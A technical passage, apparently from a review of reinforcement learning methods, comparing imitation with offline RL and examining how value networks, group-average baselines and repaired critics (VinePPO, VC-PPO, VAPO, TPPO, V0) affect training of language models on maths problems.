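For 50 states, a length of 100 and a million transitions, the bound with perfect data is 0.005 for imitation and 0.076 for reinforcement learning. If C rises to 1.01, the imitation bound rises to 0.505, while the reinforcement learning bound stays at 0.076. More data will not reduce most of that 0.505, because the first term in the imitation bound doesn't contain N. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual losses may be much smaller. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with perfect expert data and no further assumptions, no method can improve on imitation's worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

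Reinforcement learning can still outperform imitation on near-expert data if only a few moments in the task are critical. A robot crossing an open room can take many routes, and rewards are enough to identify an acceptable one. It needs the expert's exact action only at a narrow doorway. Imitation trains the robot to copy the expert everywhere, including where precision doesn't matter. Reinforcement learning loses this advantage along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal. Reinforcement learning also has an advantage on long tasks when the data contain useful pieces of failed attempts, which the value function can join into a successful route.

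Kumar and colleagues' experiments support this, with a large caveat about tuning. The table gives success rates. "Tuned" means that they adjusted the value network to reduce overfitting or underfitting, using only the recorded data. The noisy data came from imperfect versions of the scripted expert, including their failures, and was equal in size to the expert data.

| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
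|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.2% | 20.8% | 55.9% | – |
| Large maze | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Opening a door with a robot hand | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% | – |
| Open a drawer, then grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close a drawer, open another, then grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an object, open a drawer, then grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Untuned CQL did worse than imitation on most of these tasks, but tuning put it ahead on four of the six. The biggest gains came from the noisy data, which let the value function learn what happens after a mistake. Anyone who has clean demonstrations and doesn't want to tune would do better to start with imitation. CQL is most useful for long tasks with cheap, imperfect data.

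### Is the value function really the weak point?

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, dispute that bad value estimates, the cause described so far, explain the failures of current offline learning methods. Even with good value estimates, a method can fail to turn them into a good policy, or the policy can fail in states that the data do not contain.

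To separate the causes, they trained the value function first and then derived the policy from it, varying the amount of data for each step independently. They did this 15,488 times across eight environments, using three methods to derive the policy. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. DDPG+BC moves the policy directly towards higher values, with a penalty for straying from the data. Best-of-N samples several actions from an imitation policy and picks the one the value function scores highest.

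The choice among these often mattered more than the choice of value-learning method. In a simulated walking task with varied, low-quality data, AWR scored 99 and DDPG+BC scored 191 from the same kind of value function. Switching to a different value-learning method changed those scores only to 94 and 193. DDPG+BC roughly matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings.

Park and colleagues give several reasons. AWR can only blend actions already in the data, while DDPG+BC can move somewhat beyond them. AWR's exponential weights also let a few transitions dominate, since a weight of e¹⁰ is about 3,000 times as large as a weight of e². Because every weight is positive, AWR also raises the probability of bad recorded actions, though by less than good ones.

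This finding is compatible with the account of extrapolation error. The value-learning methods in the study all avoid using the values of untried actions during training, and all three ways of deriving a policy keep it near the data. The finding concerns what limits performance once those protections are in place. In one exception, a large maze with a reward only at the goal and long, poor-quality recordings, the value function clearly was the bottleneck. One value-learning method scored between 12 and 24 there, depending on how the policy was derived, and the other scored 0 every time.

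The remaining problem was unfamiliar states. Park and colleagues took policies trained offline on six tasks, let them keep learning by acting, and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the error hardly changed on states like those in the offline data. It fell on states that the policy itself reached, and the error on those states predicted performance best.

One remedy adjusts each action at run time in the direction that raises its estimated value, without retraining anything. It improved results on many tasks. If the value function had been the main problem, following it more closely should have made results worse. The other remedy is to collect data that cover more states, even if the actions are worse. Datasets from noisier experts generally produced better policies, which fits the large gains that CQL made from noisy data in the drawer tasks.

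## Value networks for language models compared with a simple group average

Q-learning chooses actions using its value estimates, so an overestimate can change what the agent does. In PPO, the value network only helps to estimate advantages, and at λ = 1 its errors add noise but no bias. GRPO and RLOO replace this large value network with a group average, so whether the network is worth training depends on how accurate it is.

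### An early warning from simulated robots

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined the value networks of agents that learned to control simulated walking robots with PPO or Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an older method that also limits the size of each update. On fresh data from a two-legged walker, the network's outputs were close to the targets it was trained to predict, but differed by about 50% from the rewards the agents went on to collect.

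The value network's outputs can closely match their training targets while both are wrong, because the targets were not the collected rewards. Each target was the network's own earlier estimate plus an estimated advantage, which also came partly from the network. Errors persist in Q-learning in much the same way when one estimate serves as the target for another.

Ilyas and colleagues then compared the noise in the policy gradient under three baselines: the value network, a far more accurate value function fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy, and zero (no baseline). The accurate function reduced the noise much more than the network did. At the usual 2,000 samples per update, the network looked only slightly better than zero. But agents trained without a baseline ended up with almost ten times less reward, so even this poor network was well worth using.

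### How much noise a bad baseline adds

Suppose the policy's average reward on a prompt is V. It writes an answer, receives reward R, and the update multiplies that answer's gradient by R − b, where b is the baseline. The noise in the update grows with the average square of this multiplier. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, split it into two parts by adding and subtracting V:

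R − b = (R − V) + (V − b).

Squaring this gives a cross term, 2(R − V)(V − b). It averages zero because R averages V, which leaves

E[(R − b)²] = Var(R) + (b − V)².

Var(R) comes from randomness in which answer the policy writes, and no baseline for the prompt can remove it. The other term is the baseline's squared error. If the baseline is random, this term becomes its average squared error, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from. The formula ignores the fact that answers with larger gradients contribute more noise, which means the best baseline isn't exactly V. Zeng and colleagues note that finding the exact optimum takes a lot of computation and that most methods ignore the difference.

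A value network that is 50% off can still be useful. If the true value is V, a baseline of zero has an error of V and adds V² to the noise. A baseline that is off by half adds only V²/4, so it removes three quarters of the noise that a perfect baseline would remove.

A group average is a harder rival than zero. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, Var(R) is V(1 − V), and the average of m other answers has an expected squared error of V(1 − V)/m. The totals are

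group average: V(1 − V)(1 + 1/m)

value network with a typical error of e: V(1 − V) + e².

A value network is a better baseline for a prompt than the group average only if its typical error e is smaller than the group average's standard error, √(V(1 − V)/m), where V is the policy's chance of solving the prompt and m is the number of answers averaged. Suppose the policy solves a prompt half the time and samples eight answers. Each answer's baseline is the average reward of the other seven, so the standard error is √(0.25/7), or about 0.19. Adding the squared baseline error to the reward variance of 0.25 gives a total of 0.29 for the group average, 0.26 for a network with a typical error of 0.1, and 0.34 for a network with a typical error of 0.3.

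The next table gives the largest typical error at which a network still matches the average of the other answers.

| Answers per prompt | Policy solves 50% | Policy solves 10% or 90% | Policy solves 1% or 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A value network is most likely to beat the group average when prompts are of medium difficulty and groups are small. Small groups are common because generating answers takes a lot of compute. According to Zeng and colleagues, even industrial-scale training often uses 16 or fewer answers per prompt.

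Still, a more accurate baseline at the prompt would gain little. With eight answers and a 50% success rate, a perfect baseline would lower the total variance by only an eighth, from 0.286 to 0.25. Developers can also improve a small group's average without a network. Zeng and colleagues mix it with the average over all the other prompts in the batch, giving the batch average more weight when the groups are noisy or the prompts are similar in difficulty. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each prompt gets four answers, their formula puts about 40% of the weight on the batch average. This reduces the typical error from 0.24 to 0.18, about as much as adding two answers per prompt would. In their experiments on maths problems, with 64 questions per batch and four answers per question, the mixed baseline did better than RLOO's.

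### Why the group average is cruder partway through

The value changes as the policy writes, but the group average is the same at every token. In the multiples-of-3 problem, the value was 0.4 at the start, 0.8 after "There are six multiples" and 0.05 after "There are seven". A large group's average would be 0.4 at all three points.

This doesn't bias the update. After the correct count, 80% of answers succeed and give that line an advantage of +0.6, while 20% fail and give it −0.4. The average is 0.4, which equals the true advantage of 0.8 − 0.4. A correct line gets a negative advantage when a later mistake makes the answer fail, but this error averages out over enough answers.

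Using the group average as the baseline adds noise. In the state worth 0.8, the squared difference between the reward and an exact baseline would average 0.16. The group average is off by 0.4, which adds 0.16 and doubles the total to 0.32. In the state worth 0.05, the total rises from 0.05 to 0.17. A larger group doesn't help, because the average would still be 0.4 with a million answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same extra noise for multi-turn conversations in *SocialRL*. Each turn adds the squared gap between the state's value and the group's baseline, weighted by the size of the gradient. In their social dialogues, one conversation may have reached a compromise by a given turn while another has broken down, so a single baseline fits both badly. They chose PPO over GRPO for this reason. However, the derivation assumes that PPO's value estimates are exact, and a real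 value network adds its own errors.

A good value network could help most near the end of an answer. By then most answers are either bound to succeed or bound to fail, so exact values would leave almost no noise, while the group average leaves as much as it did at the first token.

### VinePPO: checking the values inside an answer

Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced VinePPO in 2024 as a version of PPO without a value network. At the start of each reasoning step, VinePPO samples K separate continuations from the current policy (9 by default) and uses their average reward as the value of that point. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. The rest of PPO is unchanged, so any difference in results comes from the value estimates.

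Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO and VinePPO on two language models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion. They used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH. After fine-tuning each model on a data set's training problems, they trained it further with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. With every method, the model wrote eight answers per question on each of eight passes through the data. The researchers searched widely for good PPO settings and then used the same settings for VinePPO.

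To approximate the true values, they had the policy write 256 continuations from each step in a sample of answers and averaged the rewards. The standard error of each average is at most 0.03. They then compared PPO's value network and the nine-continuation estimates with these reference values. These results are for DeepSeekMath on MATH.

An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. The accuracy of PPO's value network started low and gradually reached 65%, while the accuracy of the Monte Carlo estimates stayed between 70% and 90% throughout. The network also made some very large errors, giving high values to hopeless states and low values to promising ones.

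These percentages depend heavily on how many states have a nearly certain outcome. The average of nine rewards of 0 or 1 must be a multiple of 1/9, and neither 4/9 nor 5/9 is within 0.05 of 0.5. Nine continuations therefore can never produce an estimate that counts as correct in a state where the policy succeeds exactly half the time. The high Monte Carlo scores must come mostly from states where the outcome is nearly certain and the continuations agree.

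Choosing between steps requires only ranking them correctly, so Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested whether each method gave the highest value to the best of five next steps sampled from the same state. For most of training, PPO's value network did little better than a random pick, which is right one time in five. Monte Carlo estimation identified the best step with high accuracy throughout.

The network's error also grew at later steps of the solution. Late in training, its average absolute error was roughly 0.06 to 0.10, while that of the Monte Carlo estimates was about 0.03 or less and shrank towards the end of the solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memorised values, whereas later steps vary more. If so, the network is least reliable at the later steps, where the group average is crudest and a good value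 estimate would help most.

A test with more varied answers supports this explanation. Raising the sampling temperature makes a language model choose tokens more randomly. VinePPO learned faster at higher temperatures, but PPO didn't benefit, and its training diverged at the highest temperature.

### Accuracy against PPO, GRPO and RLOO

The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved with a single answer.

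| Model and problems | Before | RLOO | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3% | 44.5% | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8% | 36.8% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

In all four cases, VinePPO did best and PPO beat both group methods, GRPO and RLOO, by 0.3 to 6.4 points. The comparison between PPO and VinePPO is fairer, because GRPO and RLOO started from settings chosen for PPO, with some further tuning to keep them stable. A more thorough search might have narrowed their gap with PPO.

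A network that can't pick the best of five next steps can evidently still be a better baseline than the group average. The five steps may have such similar values that ranking them takes precise estimates. To reduce noise, the network's estimate only has to be closer to the state's value than the group average is. For example, the value after "There are seven multiples" is 0.05 and the group average is 0.4, so an estimate of 0.2 is poor but still much better than the average.

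Kazemnejad and colleagues also varied the number of continuations on RhoMath:

| Value estimate | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's value network | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| 1 continuation | 50.1% | 19.9% |
| 3 continuations | 51.9% | 21.2% |
| 9 continuations | 53.4% | 23.0% |

Estimating each step's value from a single continuation, which can only give 0 or 1, worked at least as well as using the value network. This may be because the single-continuation estimate's errors, although large, are random and average out over many updates, while the network's errors persist.

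### Why explained variance missed the problem

PPO's networks had not simply failed to train. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked them with explained variance, a standard measure of the quality of a value function:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values).

A perfect value network scores 1, and one that outputs the overall average for every state scores 0. PPO's value networks scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates that they are well trained.

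A value network can have a high explained variance without distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Suppose half the questions are easy, with an average value of 0.8, and half are hard, with an average of 0.2. Within each question, good steps lead to states worth 0.15 more than the average and bad steps to states worth 0.15 less. The true values are then 0.95, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05, in equal numbers. A network that outputs 0.8 for every state of an easy question and 0.2 for every state of a hard one is always off by 0.15, so its mean squared error is 0.0225. The variance of the true values is 0.1125, of which 0.09 comes from differences between questions and 0.0225 from the steps. The explained variance is therefore 1 − 0.0225/0.1125 = 0.8, although the network gives good and bad steps within a question the same value.

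Most of the variance in this example lies between questions, and a group average already captures that part. A high explained variance over a mixed batch is therefore weak evidence that a network adds anything to the group average. Calculating explained variance within each question would be more informative, since the network in the example would score 0. Kazemnejad and colleagues don't show that their networks had learned only the difficulty of each question, but the networks trained on the same questions eight times and could have memorised it.

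### Predicting whether the value rises or falls

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, used a different diagnostic in October 2026. They checked whether a PPO critic's output moves in the right direction as an answer unfolds. At λ = 1 the advantage at token t is R − V(sₜ), and every token in an answer shares the same R. Subtracting the advantages of two neighbouring tokens gives

Aₜ − Aₜ₊₁ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

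If a token lowers the chance of success, it should get a lower advantage than the token after it. A critic whose output rises at that point reverses the order. (When λ is below 1, the difference also depends on the advantages of later tokens.)

In one example, the policy wrongly stated that x = 0 was the only solution to an equation. The policy's chance of success fell by 0.992, according to Monte Carlo estimates, but the critic's output rose by 0.036. With accurate values and a final reward of 0, the wrong statement would have had an advantage of about −0.99, and the text after it an advantage of almost 0. With the critic's values, the two advantages were nearly equal, and the wrong statement's was slightly higher.

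To see how common this was, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on maths problems. At each of five checkpoints, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 64 training problems. The researchers then estimated the value at nine points in every answer, from 10% to 90% of its length, using 128 continuations per point. Sign accuracy is the share of intervals between neighbouring points in which the critic's output and the Monte Carlo estimate moved in the same direction. It was 50.3% at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, while guessing at random would give about 50%.

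Noise in the Monte Carlo estimates accounts for some of this. When the success rate is near a half, the difference between two averages of 128 continuations has a standard error of about 0.06, so many small changes will appear to have the wrong sign. This pulls any critic's score towards 50%. But Wang and colleagues also trained standard critics on a fixed policy, and the sign accuracy of those critics was 50.5% on all non-zero changes and 51.2% on changes larger than one standard error. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. A moving target can't be the whole explanation either, because the policy was fixed. The test is also hard. The redesigned critic that Wang and colleagues propose reached only 53.9% on the larger changes.

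The score's decline during training is less certain than its low level. The score includes only intervals with a non-zero Monte Carlo change, and their number fell from 2,765 to 1,991 during training, so the last score comes from a smaller and possibly harder set.

A critic that can't track changes within an answer offers little beyond a group average. In the same study, PPO did slightly worse than GRPO on maths. The first two rows below are averages over seven maths benchmarks, with eight answers per prompt during training. The third row gives the overall maths score for a smaller model.

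| Model | Before | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.0% | 35.4% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.1% | 38.5% | 37.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.6% | 19.0% | 16.3% |

On three benchmarks outside maths, GRPO scored higher than PPO with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model (65.6% to 62.8%), while PPO scored higher with the 8-billion-parameter one (67.6% to 65.2%). These results are less favourable to PPO than those from the VinePPO experiments. The reason isn't clear, because the models, problems and tuning all differed. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, and a single reward at the end of a long answer gives the critic very little information about which part mattered.

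### Extra sampling or a second network

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the value network and its optimiser data need about 112 GB of GPU memory, which doubles PPO's memory use. The value network also needs its own training at every update. Zeng and colleagues add that it brings more settings to tune and more code to maintain.

VinePPO saves that memory but generates much more text. If an answer has ten steps of equal length and the policy writes nine continuations from the start of each, the continuations add up to about fifty full answers. Training slowed by much less than this, because modern software generates many continuations in parallel. An average training step on MATH took 380 seconds instead of 80 for the 1.1-billion-parameter model, and 583 seconds instead of 312 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

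VinePPO made up for its slower steps by learning more from each one. On MATH, it reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.5 times less time with the larger model, and in 3.0 times less time with the smaller one. On GSM8K, where answers are shorter, it was 2.2 times as fast as PPO with the larger model. It also overtook GRPO and RLOO sooner on the same hardware. Using more continuations, at least up to nine, made each step slower but training faster overall. Time is a fairer comparison here than the number of training answers, which leaves out the continuations.

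These savings come from fairly short solutions and may not carry over to long ones. If an answer becomes ten times as long and its steps stay the same length, it has ten times as many starting points, and the average continuation is also ten times as long. The total continuation text grows a hundredfold, while the answer grows only tenfold. Wang and colleagues used only nine starting points per answer and still needed 5.9 million continuations to check 5,120 answers.

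Arranging the extra text as a tree can make it more useful. *TreeRPO* (2025) branches at intermediate steps, estimates each step's expected reward using the answers that continue from it, and compares steps within the same group, as GRPO does with whole answers. Training with this method raised Qwen-2.5-Math's average accuracy from 19.0% to 35.5%, but a comparison with the model before training doesn't show how much the step-level values contributed.

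GRPO and RLOO use every answer in a group as training data, but they need several answers to each prompt. With only one, GRPO's group average equals that answer's reward, so the advantage is always zero. PPO can learn from a single answer per prompt. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base, PPO averaged 37.4% on the maths benchmarks with one answer per prompt and 37.5% with eight. When each attempt is slow or expensive, or the system can't return to an intermediate state and try again, even a mediocre value network may be more practical than a group average.

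## Attempts to repair the value network

A value network can fail because values are hard to learn or because developers have set it up badly. Several research groups take the second view. They blame the network's starting weights, training targets or structure, and propose a repair for each. PPO with a repaired network usually does much better than ordinary PPO, but its lead over methods that use a group average instead of a value network is less certain.

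### Starting from a reward model

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition maths problems that need long reasoning. With ordinary PPO, accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the answers became much shorter. The verifier checked only the final result, so the reward did not favour short answers. The researchers traced the problem to the value network, which they had initialised from a reward model, as is common in RLHF.

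A reward model learns to score finished answers, and it tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. When it is used as a value network, its values therefore rise along the answer even when the chance of success stays the same. Suppose the value rises by 0.001 with every token. At λ = 0.95, these rises add about 0.020 to the advantage of a token far from the end, 0.013 for a token 20 places from the end, and 0.001 for a token one place from the end. Training then favours early tokens over late ones, and the policy learns to stop sooner.

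The remedy is value pretraining. Before training the policy, developers hold it fixed, sample answers from it, and train the value network on the rewards until its loss settles. With this change, the answers no longer collapsed. After the same amount of policy training, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the value network overfitted in the 150-step run.

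### Separate lambdas for critic and policy

The second fault was in the critic's training targets, which also depend on λ. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the target for a token 100 places earlier. The rest of that target comes from the critic's own value estimates for later tokens. In an answer of several thousand tokens, the final reward therefore has almost no direct effect on the targets for most tokens.

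Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1.0 for the critic, so that every token's target is the reward the answer received. They kept λ at 0.95 for the policy, whose updates are more sensitive to noise. They argue that this combination adds no bias, but their argument applies only to the value subtracted as a baseline. Because the policy's λ is below 1, errors in the values predicted at later tokens still bias its update.

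Lowering the policy's λ reduced variance enough to outweigh the added bias. With the critic's λ at 1.0, AIME accuracy was 29.4% when the policy's λ was also 1.0, 41.9% at 0.99, 41.3% at 0.95 and 34.3% at 0.9. In the same setting, ordinary PPO reached 5.6% and GRPO 35.8%. When the researchers allowed longer answers, their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%. The two methods scored about the same on science questions and programming contests.

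### VAPO against methods without a value network

The same company, ByteDance, extended VC-PPO a month later. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and made the policy's λ depend on the answer's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l).

This gives 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. Each token's advantage then depends mainly on changes in value over the next 5% of the answer. The final reward has a weight of about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, in the first token's advantage, so the advantages for most of the answer depend on the critic.

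The next table gives AIME 2024 scores for models trained from Qwen2.5-32B. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO. The scores for GRPO and DAPO come from earlier publications by other teams.

| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate lambdas | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
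| VAPO without a looser upper limit on policy changes | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without several answers per prompt | 55 |

Three runs of VAPO all peaked at scores of 60 or 61, and VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60% as many updates. A badly initialised critic was far worse than no critic. Part of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO comes not from the critic but from training the policy to imitate its own correct answers. Without that training, the lead shrinks to four points, though DAPO might have gained from it too.

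The advantage also did not appear in a later test on smaller models by Wang and colleagues, who proposed the redesigned critic TPPO. In their test, VAPO scored 32.0% and GRPO 35.4% on a 4-billion-parameter model, and 37.6% and 38.5% on an 8-billion-parameter model. However, their description of VAPO doesn't mention value pretraining, the component whose removal reduced performance the most in the original experiments.

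### A critic that writes out its reasoning

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that better training isn't enough, because an ordinary value network has to produce its estimate in one pass. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass, and judging a half-finished solution may take many more. Their theory concerns specially constructed problems and doesn't show that judging ordinary maths solutions takes more steps than one pass allows.

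Their experiments give it some support. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often one fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, would succeed. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than small ones, and accuracy varied sharply across ten repeated runs.

One method uses a language model as a generative critic. The method splits each answer into segments of about 120 tokens. At each boundary, the critic reads the problem and the partial solution, writes about 300 tokens of analysis, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the method converts to a value between 0 and 1. The critic's instructions also state the policy's size and recent average reward, because the same partial solution has a higher value under a stronger policy. The method estimates the value at the prompt from the sampled answers instead of the critic.

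Training has three stages:

1. The critic imitates analyses written by GPT-5, which mainly teaches it a stable format and length.
2. With the policy fixed, reinforcement learning gives each estimate v a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where r is the answer's actual result, 0 or 1. If the true chance of success is 0.3, an estimate of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, an estimate of 0.5 earns 0.75 and an estimate of 0 earns 0.70.
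3. The critic and the policy train together.

Most of the improvement came from the second stage, which cut the critic's mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.051. Skipping the first stage gave nearly the same result, 0.056. GPT-5 without this training had an error of 0.129. In a separate comparison, the generative critic's error was 20% lower than an ordinary critic's on familiar kinds of problem and 39% to 53% lower on three other sets. It picked the best of eight possible next segments 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for a random choice.

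The policy improved less. The next table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks after 200 training steps and an estimate of the total computation, including any pretraining.

| Method | Average accuracy | Runs | Computation relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.0% | 3 | 1 |
| VC-PPO | 50.9% | 3 | 2.1 |
| Generative critic | 51.9% | 1 | 4.5 |

The generative critic's lead over VC-PPO comes almost entirely from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small sets of competition problems. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods scored within about half a point of each other. VC-PPO's three runs differed by 0.8 points, so the generative critic's single run at 51.9% is encouraging but not conclusive. However, Shan and colleagues report that the gap was still widening late in training.

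Each training step used about 2.1 times as much compute as a PPO step. Judging the solution at fewer points would reduce this, but the researchers only calculated the savings and didn't test how much accuracy would drop.

### TPPO: adding up the evidence

Other repairs keep the single pass and change what the network outputs or learns. *Start Classifying* (2026) treats value prediction as classification instead of regression. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that critics preserve differences in value between answers but lose the changes in value within each answer, which it calls value flattening. Wang and colleagues' redesigned critic, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), is meant to model those changes directly.

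With a final reward of 1 or 0, the value V is the probability of success given the text so far. Each new token is evidence about the outcome. The probability that the policy writes the token and then succeeds is V × P(token | success). The probability that it writes the token and then fails is (1 − V) × P(token | failure). Dividing the first by the second gives the new odds of success:

V′ / (1 − V′) = V / (1 − V) × P(token | success) / P(token | failure).

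Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of V′ = log-odds of V + log [P(token | success) / P(token | failure)].

The same rule applies to a whole line. In the multiples-of-3 problem, "There are six multiples" raised the value from 0.4 to 0.8. The odds rose from 0.67 to 4, a factor of six, so the line must be six times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones. The log-odds rose from −0.41 to 1.39, an increase of log 6, or 1.79. "There are seven" lowered the log-odds by 2.54.

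An ordinary critic outputs a separate value at every token. TPPO's critic outputs one number f at every token and adds them up:

V̂ₜ = σ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₜ).

Training compares every V̂ₜ with the final result R, using a cross-entropy loss of −log V̂ₜ for a right answer and −log(1 − V̂ₜ) for a wrong one. Because fᵢ is part of every sum from position i onward, the gradient of the loss with respect to fᵢ is proportional to the total of V̂ₜ − R over those positions. The critic needs no extra sampling or labels for individual steps. The learned fᵢ are not guaranteed to match the true log ratios, because only their sums enter the loss.

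With eight answers per prompt, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with TPPO averaged 41.6% on seven maths benchmarks, 7.0 points higher than with PPO and 6.2 points higher than with GRPO. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 45.9%, 8.4 points higher than with PPO and 7.4 points higher than with GRPO. On Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, TPPO's lead over GRPO was less than a point. On five programming benchmarks, TPPO beat PPO by an average of 7.0 points, but nearly half of that came from one benchmark on which PPO training had made the model worse.

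### Why would a slightly better critic help so much?

With the policy fixed and the same loss for both designs, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of value changes correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the standard critic. This two-point improvement is small compared with the eight-point gain in the policy's accuracy.

The gap in sign accuracy grew to between 3.9 and 6.8 points when the critic and policy trained together. Sign accuracy may also be the wrong measure, because these experiments used λ = 1. In that setting a token's advantage is R − V̂ₜ, so the size of the critic's error matters more than the direction of its small changes. On AIME answers, TPPO's average error was lower than PPO's at every position tested.

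Wang and colleagues also compared the signs of the advantages with those from Monte Carlo values. Over the last four checkpoints, TPPO's signs agreed 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. This gap need not reflect better credit assignment, because TPPO's agreement rate depends only on how many states still have an uncertain outcome. TPPO's values always lie between 0 and 1, so its advantage is positive for every right answer and negative for every wrong one. The Monte Carlo advantage has the same sign unless all the continuations end the same way as the original answer, in which case it is zero and counts as a disagreement.

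The other figures fit this explanation. At the five checkpoints, TPPO's gains in advantage-sign accuracy were 1.8, 15.3, 16.6, 19.9 and 19.4 points, and its lead in the share of intervals with any measurable change in value was 1.9, 13.8, 14.8, 19.8 and 18.9 points. By the last checkpoint, about half of the intervals in PPO's answers showed no measurable change, compared with a third in TPPO's.

PPO's policy wrote answers whose outcome was settled early more often than TPPO's did. TPPO's policy also kept more randomness in its choice of tokens and had smaller gradients. Steadier training and continued exploration could explain a large gain even if the critic is poor at identifying the step that went wrong.

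The critic's outputs are consistent with this. Its first output was almost identical for every prompt, so the starting value was about 0.49 whether the problem was easy or hard. Later outputs averaged −0.0005 with a standard deviation of 0.002, so jumps as large as the 1.79 in the multiples-of-3 example must be very rare. The critic apparently supplies a baseline that drifts slowly over the answer. Giving the starting value its own output layer made it vary more between prompts but made training less stable.

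Part of the gain also comes from the loss function. An ordinary critic with cross-entropy loss did better than standard PPO but worse than TPPO. TPPO with squared error deteriorated early.

The comparison methods may also have been weak. On six benchmarks used in both papers, Wang and colleagues' TPPO averages 50.1% with Qwen3-8B-Base, and their GRPO averages 43.4%. Shan and colleagues' ordinary GRPO run averages 50.2% from the same starting model. The results aren't directly comparable because the training problems and test settings differed, but they suggest that GRPO, which uses a simple group average, could achieve much of TPPO's improvement with better settings or data.

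### Predicting success only at the prompt

Two other methods improve only the value estimate at the prompt and do not estimate values within the answer. One of them, *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), avoids retraining the value network whenever the policy changes. V0 takes as input the policy's recent record, which lists 256 earlier prompts and whether the policy solved each one. When the policy improves, developers update the record without changing V0's weights.

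A language model with fixed weights turns each prompt into a vector, and a small trained adapter condenses the vector. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, then compares the new prompt with the record. V0 could do fairly well in training just by learning which policies are strong, so the training loss also rewards it for ranking two prompts correctly given the same record.

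Zhang and colleagues measured how often a prompt the policy usually solves gets a higher estimate than one it usually fails. In the first pass through the training data, V0 ranked such pairs correctly 88% to 89% of the time for three policies, against 64% to 73% for an ordinary value network. On prompts neither had seen in training, V0 scored 69% to 71%. The ordinary network scored 51% to 56%, barely better than chance, so much of its accuracy on the training prompts came from memorizing them.

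V0's main use in training is to decide how many answers to sample for each prompt. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. V0 can direct sampling towards prompts with a less certain outcome, even ones the policy has never tried. This improved results on OlympiadBench, a set of hard maths problems, by about 2% over similar allocation without V0. *S3AC* (2026) gets similar guidance by combining a critic that it trains anyway with each prompt's past success rate. It applies its method to models of up to 397 billion parameters.

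### Shrinking noisy averages

The other method is the mixed baseline of Zeng and colleagues, also called a shrinkage baseline. Its formula is

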